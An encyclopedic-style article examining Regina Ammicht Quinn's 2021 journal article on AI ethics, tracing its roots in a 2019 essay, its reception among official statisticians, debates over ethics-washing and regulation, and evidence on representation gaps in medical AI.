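# Regina Ammicht Quinn's "Artificial intelligence and the role of ethics" (2021)

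## The article, its occasion and its reception

*Artificial intelligence and the role of ethics* (2021) is an article by Regina Ammicht Quinn, a professor of ethics at the University of Tübingen in Germany. It appeared in the *Statistical Journal of the IAOS*, the journal of the International Association for Official Statistics (volume 37, issue 1, pages 75–77). Ammicht Quinn describes what ethics can contribute to the development of artificial intelligence (AI), identifies two ways in which data can misdescribe people, and argues that trust in AI systems depends on regulation.

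This account of the article is based on its abstract and a short summary by the journal's editor, not the full text. A 2019 newspaper essay and the slides of a February 2021 talk show Ammicht Quinn's wider views, but they are not evidence of what the three-page article contains.

### The author and the abstract

Ammicht Quinn wrote for a statistics journal as an ethicist involved in German AI policy. In early 2021 she was executive director of Tübingen's International Center for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities and director of the university's Centre for Gender and Diversity Research, according to her biography in IAOS's *United Nations Statistical Commission 2021 Side Event* (2021). Her studies had included theology and literature. She advised the German research ministry on security research and sat on the steering committees of Lernende Systeme ("learning systems"), the ministry's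 platform for AI, and of a research cluster on machine learning in science.

In her abstract, Ammicht Quinn writes that ethics asks how the principles and values of a democratic society can carry over into a digital one. She denies that it works on AI like a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane, a restraint far too weak for the machine. She lists five subjects that discussions of AI ethics commonly cover (transparency, accountability, explainability, fairness and trustworthiness) and adds two others. The first is "representation gaps", where data under-represent or misrepresent minorities, or women, who are a majority. The second is "data silhouettes", where data alone seem to decipher a person's body, self and life.

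From this she concludes that the parts of human life that can't be put into numbers matter as much as the parts that can. The effects of quantification, the turning of people and social life into numbers, therefore need continuous scrutiny. In the last sentence she writes that good rules do not obstruct research and business, and that AI systems need such rules if people are to trust the systems. This is a claim about trust, which people sometimes give to things that do not deserve it. Trustworthiness appears only in the list of five familiar subjects.

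The abstract presents a set of theses, with no case, figure or measurement. It does not explain how Ammicht Quinn supports the step from faulty data to the claim that what cannot be counted is equally important.

### An article on AI among papers on the misuse of statistics

Official statistics are figures, such as population counts and consumer price indices, that national statistical offices and other public bodies produce for government and the public. According to IAOS's *2020-21 Annual Report* (2021), their purpose is to inform the decisions of governments, businesses and civil society, and to let citizens hold decision makers to account. In *Quality Dimensions of Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, a presentation from Germany's Federal Statistical Office, Dumpert (2024) quotes the German law under which federal statistics cover "mass phenomena" and must be neutral, objective and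 professionally independent.

Most public worry about AI is instead about automated decision-making, the use of software to decide about people or to produce the score or recommendation on which a decision rests. A statistical office also handles records of individuals, but only to describe groups, so different mistakes count as serious. If its software assigns one person to the wrong occupation, Dumpert (2025), in *On the Interplay of Legal Requirements, Quality Aspects and Ethical Risks*, does not regard the error as critical so long as the resulting statistics are accurate enough. The same error can matter a great deal to someone whose loan or medical treatment depends on the classification. German law reflects this difference. Data protection rules give people a right not to be the subject of automated decisions, and in a 1983 ruling on the census the Federal Constitutional Court forbade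 combining statistics and personal data in ways that permit profiling.

A general article on AI ethics is a little odd in a journal for official statisticians, and odder still in a section on the misuse of statistics. Ammicht Quinn's was the second of five contributions to that section. In the first, an interview, the philosopher Jennifer Saul discussed lying and misleading with figures. John Pullinger, then president of the IAOS, examined the safeguards against misuse. Andreas Georgiou, a former head of the Greek statistical authority, argued that manipulating official statistics is a kind of corruption, and the economist Victor Beker described how the Argentine government interfered with its consumer price index in 2007. These four contributions deal with people who mislead or interfere, whereas the gaps and silhouettes in Ammicht Quinn's abstract can arise without anyone doing either.

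Two things explain the article's placement. First, the organisers understood the problem broadly. In its announcement of a related event, IAOS traced false statistics to deliberate deceit but also to inadequate design, implementation or communication. A dataset that leaves out part of the population fits that description even if nobody lied. Second, the editors were worried about new producers of figures. For the online debate that accompanied the issue, the *Statistical Journal of the IAOS*'s *Misuse of Statistics* (2021), they drafted five statements for comment. The second statement listed AI and algorithms, along with big data, as reasons for more vigilance, since many of the people now producing and using statistics do not know the profession's rules. The editors added that official statisticians had "unconsciously neglected" the damage these methods might do to the profession's own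 trustworthiness, a subject on which an ethicist of AI was a sensible person to consult.

It is less clear whether she wrote about it. Her abstract does not contain the word "statistics" or mention statistical offices, probably because of where the text came from.

### From a Stuttgart lecture to the journal

On 6 November 2019 the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a German national daily, printed an essay by Ammicht Quinn titled *Die Vermessenheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2019), roughly "The presumption of artificial intelligence". According to a note at the end, she had given it as a lecture at the University of Stuttgart, in a series on the future of the brain that the newspaper ran with the Hertie Foundation, a German charity. Her audience was the general public, and she took most of her examples from medicine.

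Much of the 2021 abstract is recognisably an English version of this essay. The bicycle brake appears in both, but only the essay names its source, the sociologist Ulrich Beck. Four more sentences from the essay appear in the abstract in the same order, with small changes.

| Subject | Essay of 2019 | Abstract of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The task of ethics | To ask how democratic principles translate into a digital democratic society | The same, for "principles and values" |
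| What numbers leave out | The non-quantifiable areas of life are important too | They are as important as the quantifiable ones |
| Quantification | Its effects on social life and on the individual need examination | Its effects on social life, politics and the individual need continuous examination |
| Regulation | Good regulation can create trust in AI systems | Good regulation is necessary to create that trust |

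Three of the four changes make the claim stronger or wider. The essay holds that the uncountable side of life also matters, while the abstract holds that it matters equally. Regulation, which can create trust according to the essay, becomes necessary for trust in the abstract. Translation may account for some of this, since the English of the abstract's last sentence is faulty ("but that is necessary to create trust"), so the shift from "can" to "necessary" is a weak basis for interpretation.

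The abstract is also narrower than the essay. Ammicht Quinn closed the essay with four demands for greater awareness. The 2021 abstract repeats two of them, on the limits of numbers and on regulation, but omits the other two. In one, she asked for the humanities and social sciences to work on AI as equal partners, with better funding than short-term posts provide. In the other, she wanted people to see the energy, raw materials and hidden labour behind AI systems, including the workers who label training data and the electronic waste that ends up in poorer countries. The abstract adds mostly vocabulary. The essay already describes both data problems in medical settings, but without the names she gave them in 2021.

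The article very likely grew out of the lecture, which would explain its general character. A comparison with the abstract cannot show how much of the essay's body went into the three pages.

### The event of February 2021

Ammicht Quinn spoke to statisticians about statistics at a two-hour webinar on 22 February 2021, "Misuse of Statistics: Time to Speak Out". The IAOS and the International Statistical Institute held it alongside the annual session of the United Nations Statistical Commission, the body that oversees official statistics worldwide. Pullinger chaired the webinar, Ammicht Quinn was one of four main contributors, and six other people spoke more briefly. Four of the five authors in the journal's section on misuse were on the programme, so the section and the webinar were largely one project.

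Unlike the abstract, Ammicht Quinn's slides (*Ethics and Statistics*, 2021) are about statistics throughout and never mention AI. She divided the statistician's responsibility into "internal" and "external" parts. The internal part is professional conduct, such as avoiding biased data, misleading analysis and cherry-picked results. The external part is the profession's responsibility to society, which includes being open about uncertainty and attending to the political effects of published figures. She also argued that ethics and statistics need each other, partly because both deal with uncertainty and partly because ethical judgements combine empirical knowledge with norms. The talk and the article share the phrase about translating democratic principles into a digital society, and a concern with what numbers leave out.

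The webinar drew 283 people, by IAOS's count, slightly more than the 269 at one on the same theme in October 2020. Pullinger wrote afterwards that most of them stayed for nearly the whole session. This is good evidence that official statisticians cared about the misuse of statistics in early 2021, but very little evidence about the article's reception, since the audience had come for eleven speakers and Ammicht Quinn's talk was a different text.

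### Responses to the article itself

The editor's summary is the only recorded direct response to the article from the time. It stays close to the abstract, except that the editor presents the two data problems as results of AI, whereas Ammicht Quinn locates them in data and does not name AI as their cause. The difference matters for official statisticians, who could have gaps in their data without using any AI. The summary is weak evidence of how the article was received, because introducing every paper in an issue is part of an editor's job.

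Six people commented in the *Statistical Journal of the IAOS*'s online discussion, and none of them mentions Ammicht Quinn, her article or AI, although the editors' introduction referred readers to all five contributions for background. The editors' fifth statement also called for "a new culture of thinking about ethics in statistics", which is close to Ammicht Quinn's own subject.

The contributors to the discussion wrote about institutions. Hernán Muñoz, formerly of Argentina's statistical office, developed his proposal for an independent body to watch over the Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, the profession's standards since 1994. Walter Radermacher wanted a second channel of monitoring, rooted in civil society. Steve MacFeely, writing from a United Nations address, picked out four speakers from the webinar, among them Pali Lehohla, a former head of South Africa's statistical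 office, who had asserted that the use of digital data breaches human rights. Lehohla's claim, as reported by MacFeely, was the closest the discussion came to Ammicht Quinn's concerns.

Six commenters are a small sample, and most were reacting to the webinar. IAOS acknowledged in its annual report that the journal's discussions in late 2020 had attracted few contributions, so the lack of response to the article there is weak evidence that statisticians ignored it.

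Citations would be a better measure, but the record is incomplete. Searches of the web, PubMed and a large preprint server up to December 2026 found no confirmed citation and no citation count. The article may still have been cited, because none of these sources is a citation index and possible citing works from 2025 remain unchecked. Searching only for the author's double surname, "Ammicht Quinn", can also miss entries, because the library record files her under "Quinn".

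Interest in the subject has continued. The journal, now published by SAGE, carried a section of four papers on the principles and ethics of official statistics in its March 2025 issue (IAOS, 2025). Dumpert (2025) discusses the ethical risks of machine learning in a statistical office, almost the same question that the editors raised in 2021. He drew his list of six risks from frameworks by Statistics Canada, the UK Statistics Authority and the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, and does not cite Ammicht Quinn. Two of the risks are close to hers: software that amplifies bias in its training data, and the "transparent citizen" whom linked data expose to profiling.

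He concludes that German official statistics need no separate ethical framework, because existing law and quality standards already deal with the risks. He makes one exception, ecological sustainability, where he finds the present rules indirect, vague or non-binding. In her 2019 essay, Ammicht Quinn had raised AI's consumption of energy and raw materials in one of the two demands that are missing from the abstract.

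## What ethics is for, and when it only lends legitimacy

The bicycle brake in Ammicht Quinn's abstract comes from *Gegengifte* ("Antidotes", 1988), where Ulrich Beck wrote that ethics "plays the role of a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane" (p. 194, cited in Hagendorff 2019). In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Thilo Hagendorff thinks the image fits AI particularly well, because companies invest huge sums in machine learning and use ethics mainly for public relations. Hagendorff worked at the same Tübingen ethics centre as Ammicht Quinn and endorsed Beck's image in the same year she argued against it.

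The image combines the claim that ethics is futile, since a bicycle brake can't stop an aircraft, with the claim that the purpose of ethics is to slow things down. In her 2019 essay *Die Vermessenheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, Ammicht Quinn grants that Beck may sometimes be right about the futility. She rejects the second claim, arguing that slowness has no value in itself.

She uses the brake to illustrate the complaint that ethics breeds a "typically German" culture of misgivings, which makes data harder to obtain and products slower to launch. This is nearly the reverse of Beck's point, because a brake too weak to slow the aircraft can't stop it from taking off either.

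Ammicht Quinn's later statements don't include the concession to Beck. In the 2021 abstract, she writes that ethics "does not put insufficient brakes on progress", which could mean that the brakes are sufficient or that ethics doesn't brake at all. The next sentence, on democratic principles, favours the second reading. In her conference slides *Data Ethics and Some Gender(ed) Ideas*, Ammicht Quinn (2024) quotes Beck and replies, "I disagree." She explains that she objects to the mindset of "move fast and break things", not to innovation, and that she wants people to care about what and who could get broken.

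Ethics can still act as a brake. A company that stops to ask who might get hurt will launch some products later and drop others. Hagendorff has the same difficulty, because he wants ethics to widen people's scope of action but also wants developers to consider refusing certain tasks. He and Ammicht Quinn can consistently say that delay is sometimes a result of ethical thinking but never its purpose. Ammicht Quinn ends the essay with a pun on this idea. *Bedenken* are misgivings, but the verb *bedenken* means to think something over. Germans use *Bedenkenträger*, "bearer of misgivings", as a mild insult for people who object to everything. Ammicht Quinn accepts the name for ethicists and recommends it to AI researchers.

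### Translating democratic principles

What ethics does instead, on her account, is translate. She puts this as a question and never as a formal argument, but the reasoning seems to run like this:

1. A democratic society rests on certain principles.
2. Digital systems change the conditions under which people can realise those principles.
3. A society that wants to remain democratic must therefore work out what the principles require of digital systems.
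4. Ethics helps with that work, and also asks who gains power through the systems and who can object to them.

Ammicht Quinn's 2024 slides list her principles as privacy, autonomy, protection from surveillance, fairness, justice, accessibility and protection from harm. The list ends with an ellipsis, so she doesn't regard it as complete. Her questions about power are in the essay, where she asks who benefits from a technology, who can contest its use or its decisions, and what people and societies come to depend on.

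The argument depends on its second premise, which is unstated but which the example of privacy makes plausible. Paper files protect people partly because searching them is tedious. Once an office can link its records by computer, keeping the same degree of privacy requires an explicit rule, such as the German Constitutional Court's 1983 ban on profiling. But it was judges who translated privacy into that rule. Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument, because even if someone has to do the work in step 3, it doesn't follow that ethicists are the right people to help with it.

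In her 2021 talk, Ammicht Quinn divides statisticians' responsibility into internal and external. The internal duties include avoiding biased data and misleading analysis, not treating "western" perspectives as self-evident, and avoiding epistemic injustice, which means wronging people by discounting what they know. External responsibility extends to the publishing environment and to "dataveillance", the surveillance of people through their data. A statistician can fulfil most of the internal duties alone, but the external ones depend on other people. For example, she can't ensure that a minister who cites her figures will mention the margin of error she published.

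Some put much more weight on professional duties. According to *What is "Ethical AI"?* (2023), AI arises from computing and statistics, so people can develop and deploy it ethically by following those fields' ethical standards. Hagendorff describes a 2018 experiment on one such standard, the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics. Researchers presented 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with ethical decisions from working life, such as what data to collect about users. They found no statistically significant difference between the answers of those who had seen the code and those who had not.

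Hagendorff concludes that the effect of such codes is "almost zero". That is a little strong, because the participants judged imagined cases and a sample of 168 could miss a small effect. The result still counts against the hope that reading a code will change how professionals behave. It is weaker evidence about codes that an employer or professional body enforces.

### Who may translate

Before she wrote about AI, Ammicht Quinn had considered the authority of ethicists in the introduction to *Ethik in den Wissenschaften*, an anniversary volume for the Tübingen centre (Ammicht Quinn and Potthast 2015). She and Potthast observed that some people expect ethics to rescue society while others fear it as a threat to freedom. They argued that both groups credit ethics with power that it does not have and ethicists do not want. In their view, ethicists should rely on good arguments and not serve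 as a "moral police". They think ethicists have to ask in each new context how far to take sides and how far to moderate between other people's positions.

This is a reasonable reply to anyone who worries about unelected experts dictating to a democracy. But nobody is obliged to follow an argument, so the more modest the ethicist's role, the more plausible Beck's charge of futility becomes.

Another objection is that ethicists may be badly placed to do the job. Van Maanen (2022) argues in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* that people who judge a practice from a distance tend to misunderstand it. Their judgements may also have little connection with the norms of the people inside it, who are then unlikely to act on those judgements. He thinks it is a mistake to start with principles and then try to translate them into practice.

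The paper also draws on Noortje Marres, who studies how technologies change democratic practices and the norms within them. Her work raises a problem for the translation metaphor, because a translator needs an original text that stays the same. Suppose people's idea of privacy changes after years on social media. An ethicist then has to choose whether to translate the old idea or the new one, and calling the work "translation" makes that choice easy to overlook.

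"Ethics" may also be more than one kind of work. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, distinguishes ethics *and* AI, ethics *in* AI and ethics *of* AI, each with its own research questions and expertise. If he is right, no single group is qualified to do all the translating.

The values can also conflict with one another. A system may need more data about a minority to treat its members fairly, but collecting that data reduces their privacy. In her 2024 slides, Ammicht Quinn acknowledges this conflict but offers no ranking of the values that would settle it.

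Perhaps a ranking isn't necessary. Van Maanen retells the experience of Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who served on an American commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s. The commissioners usually agreed on what to do in a particular case, but disagreed when they turned to their moral reasons. This is encouraging, but it is two participants' recollection of an advisory body. A legislature has to write a general rule for cases it hasn't seen, so the disagreement about reasons is likely to return.

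### Ethics-washing

Ethics-washing means displaying ethical commitments to gain approval or avoid binding rules without changing one's conduct to match. Ammicht Quinn describes this danger in her essay without using the term. She writes that ethicists used to wedge a foot in closing doors, and that the doors are now open, at least those to the antechambers and sometimes those to the broom cupboards. Companies adopt ethical guidelines, which can give them an advantage over competitors and perhaps help them get around legal rules. The 2021 abstract doesn't mention this, so the warning can't be credited to the article.

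Hagendorff explains that publishing its own principles could help a company avoid legislation by suggesting to legislators that industry can govern itself and that specific laws are unnecessary. He compared 21 sets of guidelines and found that privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17. Engineers have also developed technical remedies for problems in these areas. Only one document, the Montréal Declaration, dealt with democratic control of AI, which is close to the centre of Ammicht Quinn's concerns. That pattern would suit a company that wanted to keep its power. But scientists and governments wrote many of the guidelines and mostly left the subject out too, so the pattern doesn't prove bad faith.

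Showing that a company is ethics-washing requires comparing its words with its conduct, and individual cases support different conclusions. Google withdrew from Maven, a military project, after its employees protested. Hagendorff counts this as a departure from purely economic behaviour, but adds that fear for the company's reputation may have played a part. By contrast, Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, recalls that Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru while she was trying to publish a paper on the environmental and bias effects of large language models. The Maven case shows that ethical objections can sometimes have an effect, but neither case shows how often companies keep their promises.

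Governments can also use ethicists for show. The philosophers Thomas Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh belonged to the European Union's expert group on AI, which had been working for a year and a half when the European Commission published a policy paper on AI in February 2020. In *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, they write that the Commission didn't wait for the group's final results, and that the group's members learned of the paper from the press. The Commission also ignored their proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh concluded that the few ethicists among the group's 52 members had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

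Their own article gives reasons to doubt such a sweeping verdict, though their anger is understandable. They praise the Commission for proposing compulsory checks before AI products go on sale, for recognising psychological risks and for keeping to the ideal of trustworthiness. The expert group's guidelines were about "trustworthy AI", so at least the group's central idea survived. The Commission was also preparing binding rules at the time, which would be surprising if it were using ethics to avoid legislation.

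Some critics of ethics-washing propose replacing ethics with other approaches, such as human rights law or the social study of technology. Van Maanen reports that Elettra Bietti warned in 2020 against turning a criticism of ethics-washing into a criticism of ethics as such. She seems clearly right about the logic, because misusing an argument doesn't refute it. Van Maanen agrees, but he thinks ethics was so easy to misuse because it is preoccupied with principles, which companies find easier to publish than to enforce.

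Van Maanen would begin instead with questions, three of them from the philosopher Raymond Geuss: who can do what to whom and for whose benefit, when is the right moment to act, and what makes the existing arrangements seem legitimate? He adds a fourth about whom to involve in answering them. Ammicht Quinn's essay includes the translation of principles that van Maanen criticises, but its questions about who benefits and who can object closely resemble the ones he recommends. Her abstract keeps the principles but omits the questions, which leaves it more exposed to his criticism.

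Questions, however, would probably not be much harder to misuse than principles. A company can hold a workshop on who benefits from its product and then release the product unchanged. Neither questions nor principles can prevent this unless someone has the power to stop the release.

Widder's research suggests that ethics work often has little power inside technology companies and projects. Between 2021 and 2023 he interviewed 75 technologists, most of them in companies and in North America or Europe; 57 were men. When he asked what they regarded as a chore, they most often named the paperwork before a release, including ethics questionnaires and "model cards", standard documents that describe an AI model. One engineer, the only woman on her team, completed these steps for one product and then had to complete them for every later one.

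Widder found that ethics work gained some standing when it resembled engineering and produced something measured or automated, but concerns that people drew from their own experience did not. He recruited participants partly through referrals and varied his questions, so the interviews are better evidence of how this happens than of how common it is. They still complicate Hagendorff's advice. Hagendorff praises standard datasheets for training data, which resemble model cards, as ethics that practitioners can use. The datasheets may be useful, but people who fill them in every week may come to think that a concern is not serious if the form has no box for it.

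### Regulation and trust

Binding rules are the obvious remedy when voluntary commitments can be broken without penalty. The claim in Ammicht Quinn's essay that good regulation can create trust needs very different evidence from the abstract's claim that regulation is necessary for trust. One example of a technology that people came to trust because it was regulated would support the first claim, while the second would be refuted if people trusted even one unregulated technology.

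Her own 2024 slides contain a likely counterexample to the claim that trust requires regulation. They set out the four risk levels in the EU's AI Act. Systems that threaten life or health, or manipulate vulnerable people, are banned. Surgical robots and credit checks are high-risk, chatbots are limited-risk, and video games and spam filters are minimal-risk. The Act places hardly any duties on minimal-risk systems, yet most people trust their spam filter, presumably because it works and its mistakes do little harm. The claim is more plausible for credit checks, where a mistake does more harm and the applicant can't inspect the system.

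It matters what "trust" means, because using a system is different from trusting it, and trust can be misplaced. A job applicant may send her CV through screening software she doesn't trust because the employer offers no other way to apply. A patient may trust a diagnostic program that doesn't deserve it. Regulation can make systems more trustworthy, for instance by requiring tests and giving people a way to complain. But it can also merely reassure the public, much as ethics-washing does.

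The abstract's claim is easiest to defend if it is about well-founded trust. Outsiders can't examine most AI systems, so they have good reason to trust one only if somebody with access and the power to punish has examined it for them. The argument is sensible, though independent audits or a long record of good results might also give outsiders some reason for trust. Neither the essay nor the abstract offers evidence on this. A survey showing that trust rose after a new law would need to be paired with evidence that the systems had improved.

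Metzinger and Coeckelbergh also see a conceptual problem in calling a technology, rather than the people who use it, trustworthy, because a government or company can use a reliable and transparent system for bad purposes. If they are right, trusting an AI system largely means trusting whoever operates it, and rules about the product alone can't justify that trust.

The abstract also says that good regulation is no obstacle to research and business. If "good" excludes any rule that obstructs business, this is true by definition and is no use to a legislator. As a factual claim, it is probably too strong, because checks before sale take time and money, and a small company has fewer products over which to spread the cost. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh expected a commercial reward, predicting that the whole world would want to buy environmental technology built on trustworthy European AI, but they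 gave no figures.

Hagendorff's description of the industry supports a better defence of binding rules. He writes that speed is everything in many businesses, and that skipping ethical considerations is the path of least resistance. A careful company therefore risks losing to a careless one. A rule that binds both companies burdens them, but it removes that disadvantage, provided it covers the products that do harm. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh doubted that the Commission's proposal would, because it reserved the checks for "high-risk" sectors. They feared that anything without that label could enter Europe unexamined. The Act has four risk levels instead of the original two, but a dangerous product placed in too low a category would still escape the stricter rules.

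### Whether official statistics needs a separate ethics

A public body may not need its own ethical framework if the law already translates democratic principles well. This is broadly Dumpert's view of German official statistics. With very few exceptions, German authorities need a law to compile an official statistic, so parliament weighs the ethical questions when it passes that law. An office's own ethical framework could not override parliament's decision. This is the most democratic answer so far to who may translate democratic principles, and it gives ethicists no special role.

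Dumpert's conclusion depends heavily on its setting in official statistics. German law sometimes specifies which variables a statistical office may collect, but companies train models without a prior parliamentary vote. He also limits the conclusion to work on statistical data, excluding uses of generative AI such as drafting documents, and says it holds only if the existing rules are strictly implemented.

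Dumpert and Ammicht Quinn disagree about where a statistician's responsibility ends. Dumpert holds that official statistics must represent all relevant groups correctly, and that how anyone reacts to the figures is a political, economic or personal decision. Ammicht Quinn counts the effects on society and politics among the profession's responsibilities. Dumpert's position protects neutrality, since an office that adjusted its figures because of their likely effects would deserve no trust. But a statistician can address those effects without changing the figures, by explaining their limits or objecting when a politician misuses them, and Ammicht Quinn asks for no more than that in the slides.

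Dumpert's method also relies on ethics more than his conclusion suggests. He checked the existing rules against a list of risks drawn from other bodies' ethical frameworks, and only that check showed him that the rules fall short on sustainability.

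## Representation gaps: people missing or misdescribed in data

In the abstract, "representation gaps" concern people who are under-represented or misrepresented in data. On her 2024 slides, Ammicht Quinn adds people who are missing from the data altogether. She doesn't discuss the three cases separately, but they need different remedies.

People are sometimes completely missing from data because the categories leave them out. In *Race and Gender*, Gebru describes programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Their training data often contain very few or no transgender or non-binary people. The programs can only classify people as "male" or "female", so adding photographs wouldn't help people who are neither.

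Whether a group is under-represented depends on what the data are compared with. Champetier, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm*, tested a heart-attack program on 12,630 European emergency patients with suspected heart attacks, of whom 36% were women. The fair comparison is with women's share of people who have the symptoms, not their much larger share of the population. Lindow, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, included nearly everyone who came to five Swedish emergency departments with chest pain, and 48% of them were women. The two studies had different entry rules, so the gap suggests, but doesn't prove, that some women drop out between feeling chest pain and entering a dataset on suspected heart attacks.

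People may be misrepresented in data even when they appear in it in large numbers. In Oakland, California, a survey indicated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, while police drug reports were concentrated in mostly Black neighbourhoods. Gebru recounts how a policing program trained on such reports predicted more crime in those neighbourhoods. More officers then go there and make more arrests, which become new training data, so collecting more of the same data makes the error worse.

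Ammicht Quinn distinguishes the representation gap from a "structural gap" in who works in AI and a "justice gap", the harm from biased decisions. For the structural gap, she cites World Economic Forum figures from 2018, when women were 22% of AI professionals worldwide and 16% in Germany. All three gaps can occur in one system, as they did in a hiring program that Amazon abandoned. The technology industry employed mostly men, so the program learned mainly from men's applications and unfairly marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

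Closing one gap doesn't necessarily close the others. A team of women can work with skewed data, and Ammicht Quinn warns that people don't necessarily speak for the group to which others assign them. In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) also ask who shapes the research questions, an issue that doesn't clearly fit any of Ammicht Quinn's gaps. In their example, landlords can buy software that rates tenants, but tenants have no comparable way to look up a landlord's history of unfair evictions. Even perfectly representative data on tenants would still be used to answer only the landlords' questions.

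### How an average can hide a gap

A system can look accurate while failing a minority. Suppose a diagnostic system examines 1,000 people who have melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

| | Melanoma cases | Found | Missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 720 | 80 | 90% |
| Group B | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 840 | 160 | 84% |

A developer who reports only the 84% hides that the system is four times as likely to miss a patient in B as one in A. It misses the same number of people in each group, but B is a quarter of A's size.

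Training can produce this result even when developers bear no ill will. They usually train a system to make as few errors as possible in total. Raising the detection rate by one percentage point finds melanoma in eight more people in A but only two more in B, so the same improvement counts four times as much for A. The system also has fewer examples of melanoma in B to learn from.

An unbalanced test makes the problem harder to detect. If only 50 of the 1,000 test cases came from B, the overall rate would rise to 88.5% without any improvement for anyone. The measured rate for B would also be uncertain by plus or minus about 14 percentage points, so even a developer who checked B's rate might miss the problem.

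In *Die Vermessenheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, Ammicht Quinn wrote that some systems are systematically worse at diagnosing heart attacks or melanomas in certain people because the data contain too few women or people with dark skin. She named no system or study. Such gaps are a plausible cause, but *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* lists several others that could explain apparent differences in performance between skin tones, including the mix of lesions, their location on the body, and how the picture was taken. Studies of skin imaging rarely report error rates by skin type, which makes these causes hard to separate.

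### From Gender Shades to current systems

The best-known evidence that average accuracy can mislead is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classified faces as male or female. Gebru reports error rates of at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and as high as about 35% for darker-skinned women. Earlier researchers had used geography as a stand-in for race, and none had examined skin type and gender together. Microsoft and IBM released new versions within six months, so the figures are out of date. Because Buolamwini and Gebru tested finished products from the outside, their results are good evidence of unequal errors but weaker evidence of what caused them.

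Recent tests give a more mixed picture than the 2019 essay. Champetier and colleagues tested a program that estimates the probability of a heart attack from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They measured the chance that it scores a random patient with a heart attack above a random patient without one. The program was no worse for women on this measure, which was 0.80 for women and 0.78 for men in one group of patients, and 0.84 for both in the other.

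More worryingly, the program wrongly ruled out a heart attack in 57 patients, 32 of them women. Champetier and colleagues advise caution because the number is small, but if women had 36% of the heart attacks, one would expect only about 21 women among the 57.

The gap between the sexes may come from a shortage of one kind of heart attack in the data rather than a shortage of women. More than half of the missed patients had a type 2 infarction, in which the heart muscle lacks oxygen without a new clot in an artery. This type is relatively more common in women, and it made up about 20% of heart attacks in the European data but only 5% in the Korean data used to develop the program. The European researchers didn't record ethnicity, so nobody can use their data to check for ethnic differences.

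Lindow and colleagues evaluated another program, which detected 52% of heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, compared with 23% for the usual criteria. But their main results don't include separate detection rates for women and men.

The evidence conflicts on whether AI models are worse at recognising melanoma in darker skin. A 2025 test of ChatGPT-4o on 324 images, summarised in *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, found that the model was. But *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that the same model performed similarly on light and dark skin. One reason may be that the 2025 test counted medium skin tones as "darker", while the 2026 study compared only the two ends of the skin-tone scale. For the later GPT-5.2, *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* reports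 no systematic decline in performance on darker skin when the model lists its three most likely diagnoses.

Poor performance for everyone can make a gap hard to interpret. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, four apps made the correct diagnosis in 34 of 136 attempts on the lightest skin and 25 of 136 on the darkest. Both results are poor, and the difference between them is small enough to be chance.

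Researchers can test language models more cleanly by changing a patient's description and leaving the medical facts alone. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) took 286 published cases and wrote eight versions of each, combining four racial or ethnic labels with two sexes. They gave these to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and collected 123,552 answers. Of 216 comparisons between racial or ethnic groups, ten showed statistically significant differences in accuracy, while chance alone would produce about eleven at their 5% threshold. They concluded from these ten that the models were biased, but they didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so this is very weak evidence of racial bias.

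The results are clearer for advice about care. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study in which Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some patients labelled LGBTQIA+, and suggested advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. These patterns remained after statistical correction. A model may therefore name the right disease whatever the label and still recommend different care. This looks more like misrepresentation than missing data, since the models seem to have learned associations with the labels that the medical facts don't support.

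The essay's claim was reasonable as a warning, but it doesn't hold for every medical system. Developers have to test each system, group by group, on the decisions it will influence.

### Whether more data helps

Collecting more data is the obvious remedy for under-representation. If more examples from group B raised the system's detection rate there from 60% to 80%, it would find 40 more melanomas, possibly without any loss to group A. But *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* reports that when worked examples were added to the prompts of a small model, OpenFlamingo, accuracy improved for darker skin and fell for lighter skin. Examples in a prompt aren't the same as training data, but the result shows that a correction for one group can reduce accuracy for another.

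Besides the loss of privacy, Ammicht Quinn's slides raise the "paradox of exposure" as an objection: the people who would gain most from being counted may also be in the most danger from it. She credits this to page 105 of a book by Virginia Eubanks, an American political scientist. That is probably a mistake, because *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices* (2026) attributes the phrase to D'Ignazio and Klein, who wrote *Data Feminism* (2020).

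Abortion in the United States shows how collecting data about people can endanger them. Klein and D'Ignazio note that personal data have become a legal weapon against people who seek abortions. Records that would help a health service plan for these patients could also help a prosecutor find them. Klein and D'Ignazio still want researchers to collect missing data about under-represented people.

Going uncounted can harm people too. Andrus and Villeneuve write in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) that the American public health agency asked for the race of everyone treated for COVID-19 symptoms, but state and local authorities often left it out. This largely hid the particular vulnerability of Black, Indigenous and Latinx people until the data improved.

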